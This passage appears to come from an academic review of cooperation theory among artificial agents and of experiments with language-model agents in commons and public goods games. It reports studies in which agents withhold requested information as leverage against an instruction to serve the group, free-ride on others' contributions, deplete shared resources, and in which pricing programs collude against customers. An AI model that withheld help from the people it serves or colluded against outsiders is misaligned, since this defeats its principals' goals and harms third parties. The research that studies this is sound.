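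This describes more groups than Cohen and Levesque's definition, but it gives a designer less help when something goes wrong. If the wall crew finds a crack in the foundations and leaves without telling the roofers, the roofers may wait forever. Singh regards the duty to inform others as a special convention that makes sense only sometimes, but it will often make sense for robots that depend on one another's work. Singh also intends the basic theory for an observer describing a group, not for agents deciding what to do.

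### Giving notice and asking consent

Philosophers disagree about whether a shared intention is made up of individual intentions. Michael Bratman thinks it is. On his account, two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it, each intends this partly because the other does, their plans fit together, and all this is common knowledge between them.

John Searle thinks individual intentions and mutual beliefs are not enough for people to act together. He imagines business school graduates who each believe that they can best help humanity by pursuing their own profit, and know that the others believe it too. They have the same goal, but they are not pursuing it together unless they have made a pact. Searle concludes that "we intend" is a basic kind of intention, although it exists only in the minds of individuals. Raimo Tuomela distinguishes acting as a member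 of a group from acting as a private person who happens to share the group's goal. In both views, as in team reasoning, the agent starts from "we". For Margaret Gilbert, people who act together have a joint commitment, which none of them can cancel alone.

Cohen and Levesque are closer to Bratman, since they construct joint intentions from individual goals and mutual beliefs. Their agents give notice when they stop, whereas Gilbert's view suggests that they should ask for consent. Suppose two robots are carrying a stretcher downstairs, and one decides that it has a more urgent task. A notice rule allows it to let go once the robots mutually believe that its reason for carrying the stretcher has lapsed, while a consent rule requires it to keep hold until the other agrees. The consent rule is safer for the patient, but a robot whose radio has failed can't send its consent, so the designer needs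 an exception for that case. Programmers can choose between these rules without deciding whether a we-intention is a separate kind of mental state.

### Social laws

Yoav Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a simpler device, the social law, which forbids agents from taking certain actions. Traffic rules for mobile robots are an example. A good law prevents agents from interfering with one another but leaves them enough freedom to pursue their own goals. Agents then don't need a central controller to direct every move, or to negotiate every conflict.

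Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, applies the idea to games between two agents. Let $\bar S$ and $\bar T$ be the actions that the law allows $X_1$ and $X_2$. The law is useful at level $t$ if each agent has an allowed action that guarantees it at least $t$ when the other obeys. For $X_1$, this means that

$$\max_{s \in \bar S}\ \min_{r \in \bar T}\ u_1(s, r) \ge t.$$

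A convention is the special case in which the law leaves each agent only one action.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a law against confessing guarantees each prisoner a payoff of 3, and in Hi-Lo, a law against choosing Low guarantees each player a payoff of 2. Unlike a bonus for choosing High, the Hi-Lo law does not change the payoffs, but the designer still has to know which option is better.

Early work on social laws assumed that agents would obey them, which is reasonable if one designer programs them all. With several designers, someone may gain by building an agent that breaks the law. Tennenholtz therefore looks for stable laws, under which no agent can guarantee itself more by breaking the law while the other obeys. The law against choosing Low is stable, but the law against confessing is not, because a prisoner who confesses while the other obeys gets 4 instead of 3. Tennenholtz also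 requires all of an agent's allowed actions to guarantee it the same payoff.

A law can be stable even when no useful convention is. For example, suppose two robots can each use the left corridor, use the right corridor, or block the entrance to both. Robot 1 works better near Robot 2, but Robot 2 works better alone.

| | Robot 2 goes left | Robot 2 goes right | Robot 2 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
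| Robot 1 goes left | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Robot 1 goes right | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Robot 1 blocks | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

However a convention assigns the two robots to corridors, one of them gains by switching. A law that only forbids blocking guarantees each robot a payoff of 1 in either corridor, and neither can guarantee itself more by blocking. The law works because it lets the robots choose their own corridors, which is what they disagree about.

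Tennenholtz's agents maximise their worst possible payoff rather than their expected payoff. He thinks this suits contractors, who have to promise their clients a definite number of completed tasks. In this example, an agent that maximised expected utility would also obey the law, since its payoff from blocking is never more than 0. Social laws are compatible with several rules of choice, and a stable law gives self-interested agents a reason to comply. But Tennenholtz proves that finding a stable law is intractable in general, although a restricted version of the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

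### Castelfranchi's criticism of economic rationality

Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi wanted to explain social behaviour by what goes on in agents' minds, including their beliefs and goals. *Rationality in Multi-Agent Systems* (Binmore, Castelfranchi and colleagues, 1998) reports a panel discussion in which Castelfranchi objected to how economists use the idea of rationality. He said that rational decision theory, properly understood, is an "empty shell" that implies nothing about what agents want. Economists and game theorists agree when asked, but then tend to assume that agents are selfish and seek profit. A designer who adopts their framework may import these motives by accident.

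Castelfranchi also thinks that maximising utility differs from pursuing goals. An economic agent considers all the goals it could pursue and puts its resources wherever they bring the highest return, so it treats goals with equal returns as interchangeable. A goal-directed agent looks for ways to achieve the goals that its present situation has activated. For example, a goal-directed rescue robot that finds a survivor trapped under a beam would consider how to lift the beam without first comparing the rescue with every other use of its battery. This saves computation and is often sensible, but the robot may miss a second survivor nearby whom it could have reached sooner.

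Castelfranchi sees two ways to make independent agents serve a group. One is to reward or punish them so that serving the group is in their own interest, for instance by taxing pollution. The other is to give them social motives, such as sympathy or loyalty to the group, so that they make sacrifices for it without reward. He notes that human societies use both, and recommends experiments to find out where each works better.

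Binmore replied that a workable society cannot rely on people being saints, because people respond to incentives. Therefore, only equilibria can last as social arrangements. His argument is a good reason for caution when agents have different owners, since an owner can replace a generous program with a selfish one. Unlike a government, the sole designer of a team can build agents that are saints, and has to worry mainly about faults and outsiders.

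### Standards for an AI system's role

In the 2020s, several groups of researchers have questioned whether AI conduct should be based on satisfying preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the view that an AI system should maximise one person's preferences, or a sum of many people's. They propose that each system instead meet standards suited to its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should respect its user's values, admit when it doesn't know what the user wants, leave hard choices to the user, and refuse to harm others.

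Part of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' case concerns the completeness axiom. Suppose a user cannot rank a job in Oslo against one in Lisbon, whether the Lisbon job pays a high salary or a slightly lower one. An assistant that copied these incomplete preferences might swap the better-paid Lisbon job for the Oslo job, and then the Oslo job for the worse-paid Lisbon job, leaving the user certainly worse off. Defenders of expected utility use such examples to argue that preferences must be complete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with a rule from the philosopher Elliott Thornley that an agent should never accept an option worse than one it turned down earlier. Under this rule, the assistant refuses the second swap, and the user's preferences can stay incomplete.

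They also worry about an assistant that adds up its rewards across tasks. If it earns 0.9 for an easy request and 0.5 for a hard one, it can raise its total by persuading the user to make easier requests. They suggest not ranking outcomes against each other when the sequences of tasks differ. The assistant would still try to do each task well but would have no preference about which tasks it gets. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

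When standards conflict, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to settle the matter by agreement or, failing that, by what they would agree to if they negotiated. For example, copyright holders could have a veto over a system that reproduces their stories, even if most users would enjoy it. If a system hardly affects anyone else, each person can use their own without any agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave open what makes an agreement fair. It may be enough that everyone gains from a fair starting position, or the parties may also need reasons that no one could reasonably reject.

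They accept that a single reward function can be adequate for a narrow task, such as a robot team's search, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. Their argument therefore supports Stirling's doubts about societies that serve many people more than his doubts about teams built for one purpose.

### Acting as someone in this position would

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, go further and model decisions without numerical rewards. They represent a person as a network that predicts how a text will continue, much as a language model does. The modelled person chooses an action by answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? If the text describes Alice as hungry and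 fond of apples, with an apple and a banana in front of her, the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If the text also includes her memory that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she is likely to eat the banana.

Norms come from other people's approval and disapproval. Leibo and colleagues call behaviour normative if a pattern of sanctioning encourages it and that pattern is itself a convention across much of society. An agent is sensitive to a convention if it would act differently if it remembered others acting differently. For example, an agent sensitive to the convention of saying "hello" would greet people with "duck duck duck" if that phrase replaced every "hello" in its memory.

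When norms conflict, the context determines which one the network follows. Leibo and colleagues describe someone choosing a holiday. As a health-conscious person she prefers the beach to the mountains, as an adventurous person she prefers the mountains to a foreign city, and as an intellectual she prefers the city to the beach. These preferences form a cycle, like the majorities in Arrow's problem. The way a choice comes up usually makes one side of her more prominent. If it does not, she may hesitate until she runs out of time. For disagreements between people, Leibo and colleagues rely on courts, legislatures and other ways of resolving conflict, and they deny that a society needs a common objective.

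This may be a good description of people, but it gives a designer little control over what an agent will do when its norms conflict. Leibo and colleagues stress that appropriate behaviour can be unjust. Many societies once considered slavery appropriate, and in offices today women do more than their share of unrewarding tasks. An agent that learned to fit in could learn to continue such arrangements.

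### Agreements that people would make

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that an AI system should aim to do what the people affected would agree to under ideal conditions. Working this out takes time and computing power, so they propose that the system choose among methods that need less of both, such as simulating a negotiation or applying a rule that earlier agreements support. Rules are usually good enough for familiar cases. If two rules conflict, or a rule seems to have a bad result, the system can consider what agreement the rule stands for and, if necessary, simulate a new one.

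They offer one way to make this precise. Let $\Delta u_i(x)$ be what person $i$ gains from arrangement $x$, compared with no cooperation. The system chooses the method $m$, leading to arrangement $x_m$, that maximises

$$E\left[\prod_i \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right],$$

where $C$ is the cost of using the method. The product comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. An arrangement that gives two people gains of 10 and 0 has a product of 0, while one that gives each of them 4 has a product of 16, although its sum is lower. (The formula needs a condition that nobody loses, because losses of 2 and 3 also have a positive product.)

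Levine and colleagues have therefore replaced a sum of utilities with a product, but their agent still maximises an expected value. Subtracting a penalty for computation from that product also makes the agent's choice depend on the units of utility. Suppose a simulated negotiation yields a product of 6 with a penalty of 4, and a rule yields a product of 3 with no penalty, so the rule is better by 3 to 2. Doubling the numbers for one person's utility doesn't change that person's preferences, but the products become 12 and 6, and the negotiation is then better by 8 to 6. The designer must therefore decide how to measure each person's gains before comparing them with the penalty for computation.

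To test the approach, Levine and colleagues gave language models 240 cases in which an AI agent must decide whether to break a common rule. In one, the agent needs a protected file that belongs to a research collaborator it cannot contact. In the 120 hard cases, breaking the rule benefits everyone involved, including the person the rule protects. In the 120 easy cases, only the rule-breaker benefits, and only slightly. The researchers prompted the models to follow rules, to simulate a negotiation, to choose between these methods, or simply to answer.

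All the models were nearly perfect on the easy cases. Models told to follow rules wrote little but did badly on the hard cases. Models told to negotiate were nearly perfect on the hard cases too, but wrote the most. Those that chose a method came between the two in accuracy and length, and the smallest model, o4-mini, benefited most from being able to choose.

The test shows that a prompt can change how a model reasons, but it is weaker evidence that the answers are right. Levine and colleagues defined the correct answers as the agreements a simulated negotiation should reach, so models told to simulate one had an obvious advantage. Imagined consent is also riskier than real consent, because an agent that wrongly assumes a collaborator would let it open a file will open it before the collaborator can object.

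### Whether these agents are still maximisers

A defender of individual rationality can say that all these agents maximise something. Any agent maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it does over its lifetime and 0 to everything else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that even an agent that does nothing fits such a description. Leibo and colleagues grant that one can translate their concepts into rewards, and claim only that their theory is simpler.

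This reply is correct, but a utility derived from an agent's behaviour doesn't help us build the agent. The same behaviour also need not mean that the agent maximises *expected* utility. Tennenholtz and Ronen Brafman worked out when an agent's choices can be described as maximising its worst-case payoff instead.

The objection is more interesting if the utility has to depend only on outcomes. The assistant with incomplete preferences will swap the better-paid Lisbon job for the Oslo job, and if it starts with the Oslo job, it will swap that for the worse-paid Lisbon job. If a utility for jobs explained both swaps, the worse-paid Lisbon job would have to be at least as good as the better-paid one, which the assistant denies. A utility can represent its choices only if it also depends on which offers the assistant has already turned down.

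For a designer, how agents respond to unanticipated situations matters more. An agent with a bonus for keeping promises will break one if it gains enough by doing so, while an agent with a strict rule will not. But strict rules can conflict. A scout may have a duty to report a blocked road and an order to keep radio silence, and the designer has to decide which comes first, perhaps depending on how many trucks are waiting and who might be listening. The more such exceptions the designer adds, the closer the rules come to a utility function. Tambe went back to weighing expected benefits against costs to decide when a message was worth sending, and Levine and colleagues did the same to decide when a rule was worth questioning.

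## What groups of artificial agents have done in experiments

Many recent experiments on cooperation between artificial agents use large language models, programs that learn to continue text by training on large amounts of it. A researcher writes a prompt, which describes a game and instructs the model to choose a move, and has several copies of the model play together.

Nobody has written a utility function for the game into these agents' code. A group of them may cooperate because the payoffs make cooperation worthwhile for each agent, because the models reason about the game in a particular way, because they repeat norms of fairness from their training text, or because they follow the prompt. A designer needs to know which of these is the cause, because cooperation that depends on one sentence in a prompt may disappear when that sentence changes.

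### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called GovSim. In one version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but the stock collapses for good if it falls below 5 tons.

The agents can each take 10 tons a month without shrinking the stock. Each agent then gets 120 tons over a twelve-month run, compared with 20 if they empty the lake in the first month. Even a selfish agent that looks ahead would therefore want the lake to last, though it would prefer that the others limit what they take.

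The prompts were meant to encourage neither cooperation nor greed. GPT-4o did best of the fifteen models, but it kept the resource going for twelve months in only 53.3 per cent of runs. Most of the smaller models used it up in the first month.

Piatti and colleagues blame poor reasoning about long-term effects. Models that were better at working out a sustainable catch also lasted longer in the game. When the researchers told each agent how much everyone could take before the resource shrank, groups survived four months longer on average. The idea came from the moral question "What if everybody does that?", but an agent could use the number without any moral reasoning, so the improvement may come partly from help with arithmetic.

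Instructions also affected the outcome. In another test, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a fifth agent, running on the same model, joined them. It was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) tested newer models on a similar game. Four agents share a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to $120. An agent earns $1 for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of what remains. Taking another $3 therefore earns it an extra 25 cents in that round and costs each of the others 75 cents. In some games one agent is a "boss", who chooses last after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and may take everything that is left. The table gives the percentage of runs that lasted all twelve rounds, based on five runs per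 entry.

| Model playing every role | Four equals | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o also survived every run, so this game is probably easier than GovSim, and the first column may not show progress since then. Survival is also a crude measure. Groups of four GPT-5 agents earned 925 on average, when they could have earned 1,440 by taking nothing. GPT-4o groups took less and earned 1,052.

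Selfishness alone does not explain the collapses under a king. Suppose the other three take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who also takes $15 earns $5 plus a quarter of the remaining $60, or $20 in all, and the pool refills, so twelve rounds of restraint would earn the king about $240. A king who takes everything earns $25 and ends the game. GPT-4o-mini's kings still took 96 per cent of what was left, which looks more like short-sightedness than maximising earnings. In two runs that lasted, one with GPT-4o and one with o3, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share, as a selfish agent that looked ahead would do.

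### Models that reason before they answer

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which are trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. The models played a public goods game in which each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a project that doubles them and divides the result equally among the four. A contribution returns 50 points to every player, including the contributor, so the contributor loses 50 points and the group as a whole gains 100. The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 trials.

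| Developer | Model without reasoning | Contributed | Model with reasoning | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23 | R1 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | The same, with extended thinking | 93 |

Two models from one developer can differ in more than reasoning, so a test on GPT-4o alone is better evidence of reasoning's effect. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o write out fifteen steps before deciding, its contribution rate fell from 96 to 33 per cent. In one trial with five steps, the last was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", a goal that was not in the prompt.

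The payoffs were the same throughout, so this favours changed reasoning over changed payoffs. It also makes GPT-4o's utility hard to identify. The model may have corrected a mistaken quick answer once it worked through the game, or the extra steps may have led it to treat the game as a contest, and its choices alone don't show which. Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback produces the generous first answers, and that reasoning techniques carry over a competitive approach from earlier programs that played poker. They did not test either idea, and the small drop in Claude's contributions shows that reasoning need not end them.

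When the same four agents played ten rounds together, groups of GPT-4o agents gained 3,932 points on average and groups of o1 agents gained 740. These figures appear to be the group's gains over what it would have had if every agent kept all its points, since full cooperation would add 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its own points and sharing in GPT-4o's contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less.

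An owner who looked only at individual earnings in a mixed group would choose o1, but if every owner did so, they would all earn less. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) studied this kind of selection on a larger scale and found that copying the best performers tends to lead large groups to poor outcomes. Welfare also collapsed for every model as the share of selfish agents grew. This supports Binmore's warning that generous agents may not last when owners can replace them.

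In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a longer public goods game and again found that reasoning models contributed less. Seven agents played fifteen rounds without a stated goal. Each round, they received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, one of which let members pay to reward or punish one another. Each group multiplied its members' contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. If all seven joined the same group, a contributed token returned only about 0.23 tokens to its giver.

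| Model | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning effort | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 |

The results for o3-mini complicate the title's claim, because the model contributed more when it reasoned more. But its average earnings fell from 43.7 tokens per round at low effort to 37.0 at high effort. Each agent would have earned 40 if none had contributed, so the larger contributions did not make the group better off. At high effort the agents gave almost as many punishments as rewards, and each punishment cost the group four tokens. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from single runs.

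Llama's contributions may not come from concern for the group either. Its explanation for one full contribution was that raising the project's earnings would also raise its own payoff. This was wrong under that round's division of the project, although the explanation also expressed hope that the others would reward it. An agent that contributes because of such a mistake may stop once it calculates its payoff correctly.

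If ordinary models were copying human norms, they copied how much people contribute but not how people usually enforce contributions. Llama contributed about as much as the people in the experiment that inspired this one, who averaged 18.3 tokens. But those people gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model gave more rewards than punishments.

Removing the reason to contribute is a better test for copied norms. In the collective-risk game, agents lose money with some probability if their group misses a target. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports that most models contribute roughly a fair share of the target even when the risk is zero and contributing benefits neither the agent nor the group. The models may have worked out this share from the prompt, which gives a target and a number of rounds. For example, if six agents have to raise 120 units in ten rounds, an equal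 split is 2 units each per round. An agent that simply contributes that amount will look cooperative whatever the incentives are.

Newer reasoning models seem to follow incentives more closely. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. Their choices depended strongly on their partner's strategy, more than those of models without reasoning did. Unlike the models without reasoning, they also cooperated every time in the harmony game, where cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. A player maximising only its own payoff would do the same, so these results suggest that reasoning models are better at interpreting the payoffs, not that they give more weight to the group's interests.

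### Stating the group's goal in the prompt

The obvious way to prevent free-riding is to tell the agents to serve the group. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this in a setting where agents lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model each hold different pieces of information and need pieces from one another to finish their tasks. An agent keeps any piece it sends. It earns money only for its own finished tasks, but the prompt tells every agent to "Maximize the system's overall revenue" and to cooperate.

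A simple program completed 204 tasks in twenty rounds by requesting every missing piece, answering every request and submitting every finished task. The table shows the models' results as rounded percentages of that number. In the last two columns, the system automatically made all the requests or answered all of them.

| Model | Agents do everything | System makes requests | System answers requests |
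|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |

o3 could do its own part of the work, since it reached 95 per cent when the system answered requests for it. Its groups failed mainly because agents did not send what others asked for. In their private notes, o3 agents often treated information as something to bargain with, and 39 per cent of the notes contained explicit talk of withholding or leverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had no such notes.

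The method does not perfectly separate unwillingness from incompetence. If automating requests only removed an obstacle, no model would do worse with it, but o3-mini fell from 50 to 17 per cent and GPT-5-mini from 39 to 19. The system asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, and receiving so many requests may have changed how the agents responded.

Yadav and colleagues then paid agents a bonus of $1,000 for each piece they sent, a tenth of the value of a task. o3's output almost tripled, to about 49 per cent of the simple program's. An agent that was already maximising the system's revenue would not have needed a bonus to share, so the original instruction had not made o3 do this. In another test, the researchers left the payoffs unchanged and told agents to request what they need, send what others request, and submit finished tasks at once. These rules raised o3's output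 by 83 per cent and GPT-5-mini's by 99 per cent, a larger gain than GPT-5-mini made with the bonus.

These results limit the individualist reply to Stirling. A designer may be able to put any group goal into an agent's utility, but not by writing the goal in a prompt. The model's behavior also depends on whatever else it has learned, including habits of bargaining. Training agents on a shared reward, unlike prompting them, changes the model itself. If a designer has to rely on prompts, a few specific duties may be more reliable than a goal, as advocates of joint commitments and social laws would expect.

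### Voting on who must leave

When a group can't keep all its members, it is unclear what serving the group requires. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) added lawmaking to GovSim. Five agents share a lake for twelve rounds, and each needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that cannot cover a shortfall from its savings starves and drops out. The agents can write laws as short computer programs, which take effect if a majority votes for them. A law can limit catches, move savings between agents or remove a member.

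Rehm used eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs each. When the lake could supply more than everyone needed, 52.5 per cent of runs lasted without starvation when agents could not make laws and 75 per cent when they could, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a harsher version, the lake's capacity fell to 56 units, so it could yield 28 units per round, enough for four agents but not five. No runs lasted without starvation in that version when agents had no laws, and only 2.5 per cent did when they had them.

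Two changes each raised the success rate to 27.5 per cent, or eleven runs out of forty. One was to let the models reason at greater length, and the agents removed members in all eleven of the successful runs. The other was to give the community a treasury of 100 units. If the agents keep the lake full, it falls at most 7 units short per round, so the treasury can cover the shortfall for all twelve rounds. Ten of the eleven successful groups with a treasury kept all five members.

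Rehm's main measure counts both outcomes as successes, because it treats a removed member differently from one that starves. This is reasonable for measuring whether a community avoids an uncontrolled collapse, but for the removed agent, nothing has survived intact. A designer who used the measure as the group's score would in effect be deciding that a member's interests stop counting once the others vote it out.

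In the ordinary runs, the agents rarely voted to remove an agent. About 17 per cent of proposed laws had a preview that named the agent to be removed, and fewer than 2 per cent of those laws passed. To find out why, Rehm presented the same kind of law in different ways. It received 8 per cent support when the preview named an agent who would leave at once, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. The difference remained even when voters were shown the full program.

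Rehm also added single sentences to a ballot on a law that would remove the voter. Support ranged from 2.5 to 91 per cent, depending on the sentence. Appeals to the community made agents much more willing to remove themselves, but had far less effect on their willingness to remove others. The appeals made little difference when fish were plentiful.

This resembles Bacharach's idea that people act for a team when they see a problem as the team's. The appeals seem to have mattered only when the group had a problem that a removal could solve, so the agents were not simply agreeing to any appeal that mentioned the community. But a sentence about duty to the community is also a strong hint about how to vote, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the agents adopted the group's point of view or took the hint. Their votes don't come from a fixed weighting of their own survival against the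 group's, since one sentence could reverse the result without changing the game.

### Whether a set of agents acts as one group

A group may be well coordinated even if no member mentions the group's interests. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tried to measure coordination from behaviour alone. Ten agents each guess a number, and their guesses must add up to a hidden target. They can't communicate, don't know how many agents there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. To reach a target such as 347, some agents have to guess differently from others, because ten identical guesses add up to a multiple of ten.

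One of Riedl's measures uses mutual information, written $I$, which is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $V_t$ be the group's total error in round $t$, and $X_{k,t}$ the difference between agent $k$'s guess and an equal share of the target. The measure is

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).$$

$S$ is positive when the group's present total gives more information about its next total than the separate guesses do when the information from each is added up. As a simpler example, suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $V$ records whether their choices match. If a match always follows a match and a mismatch always follows a mismatch, $V_t$ gives one bit of information about $V_{t+1}$. Neither agent's choice alone gives any, so $S$ is 1.

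A coordinated group can have a negative score. For example, if two agents always act alike and either one's action fully predicts a yes-or-no outcome whose two answers are equally likely, $S$ is $1 - 2 = -1$. Riedl therefore also measured how well sets of three agents jointly predict the group's next error, and whether agents in a group settle into different habits.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a made-up personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. $S$ was above zero in all three conditions. Only in the third condition did sets of three agents predict the group's next error better than chance. These groups also had the clearest differences between members.

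Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group, but the groups in the third condition were not significantly more successful overall. Groups did better when their members were aligned with one another and also differed in useful ways. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) takes this as evidence that coordination needs both alignment and difference. However, this is a statistical association across groups in one guessing game, and the researcher did not set the levels of alignment and difference directly.

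The experiment also does not test team reasoning, because an agent that thinks about what others might do could be looking for its own best reply rather than the group's best combination of guesses. Some agents running on Qwen3, a reasoning model, got stuck in endless loops trying to work out the other agents' thinking, much as best-reply reasoners can in Hi-Lo. A more direct test would have agents play Hi-Lo with neutral labels and vary only whether the question in the prompt is what "I" should do or what "we" should do.

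### Cooperation at outsiders' expense

In the experiments so far, more cooperation counts as better, but whether it is better depends on who is outside the group. Suppose two shops buy an item for $4 and sell it to 100 customers, who go to the cheaper shop or split equally if the prices are the same. If both shops charge $10, each earns $300. If both charge $8, each earns $200. If one charges $8 while the other charges $10, the cheaper shop gets every customer and earns $400.

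For the shops, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which high prices are the cooperative outcome. In repeated play, they can keep prices high by threatening to keep them low after any undercutting. As with the two prisoners, this requires a discount factor of at least one half. Together the shops then earn $200 more than at the lower price, and the customers pay $200 more. Anyone who would have paid $9 but not $10 doesn't buy.

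Pricing programs can learn to collude without being instructed to. In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello reported simulations in which programs learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price. The programs did not communicate. When one cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, then both gradually raised their prices again. Each program learned only from its own profit, so changed payoffs and repeated play are enough to explain the result. By pursuing their own profits, the programs served the interest of sellers as a group, though not of their customers.

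*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion as the three main ways in which systems of many agents can fail. The first two are failures to cooperate, while collusion is cooperation that ought not to happen, so a remedy for one may make another worse. o3's reluctance to share information was a fault in Yadav and colleagues' experiment, where agents that shared whenever a teammate asked would have done well. The same reluctance would be useful in agents acting for two competing sellers, because sharing their planned prices may help a cartel.

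The alternatives to individual rationality don't prevent collusion, and some would make it easier. Team reasoners who identify with the two shops would both charge $10. A joint commitment would help them keep to that price, which would meet Sugden's requirement that every member benefit, because both shops gain. In Stirling's later theory, the group's ranking must come from influences among its members, so the customers' interests would count only if the customers were members or if one of the shops already cared about them.

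One response is to have an agent serve everyone its actions affect. This suits a rescue team, whose purpose is to help people outside it, but is too demanding for a shop's pricing program. The shop has a legitimate interest in its own profit, and if every seller's program tried to maximise the total benefit to all sellers and customers, the owners would probably replace them. A more practical approach is to let the program serve its owner but forbid it to coordinate prices with competitors. The designer then has to decide whose goals the agent pursues and which outsiders' interests limit how it may pursue them, and a high rate of cooperation among the agents is not enough to answer either question.
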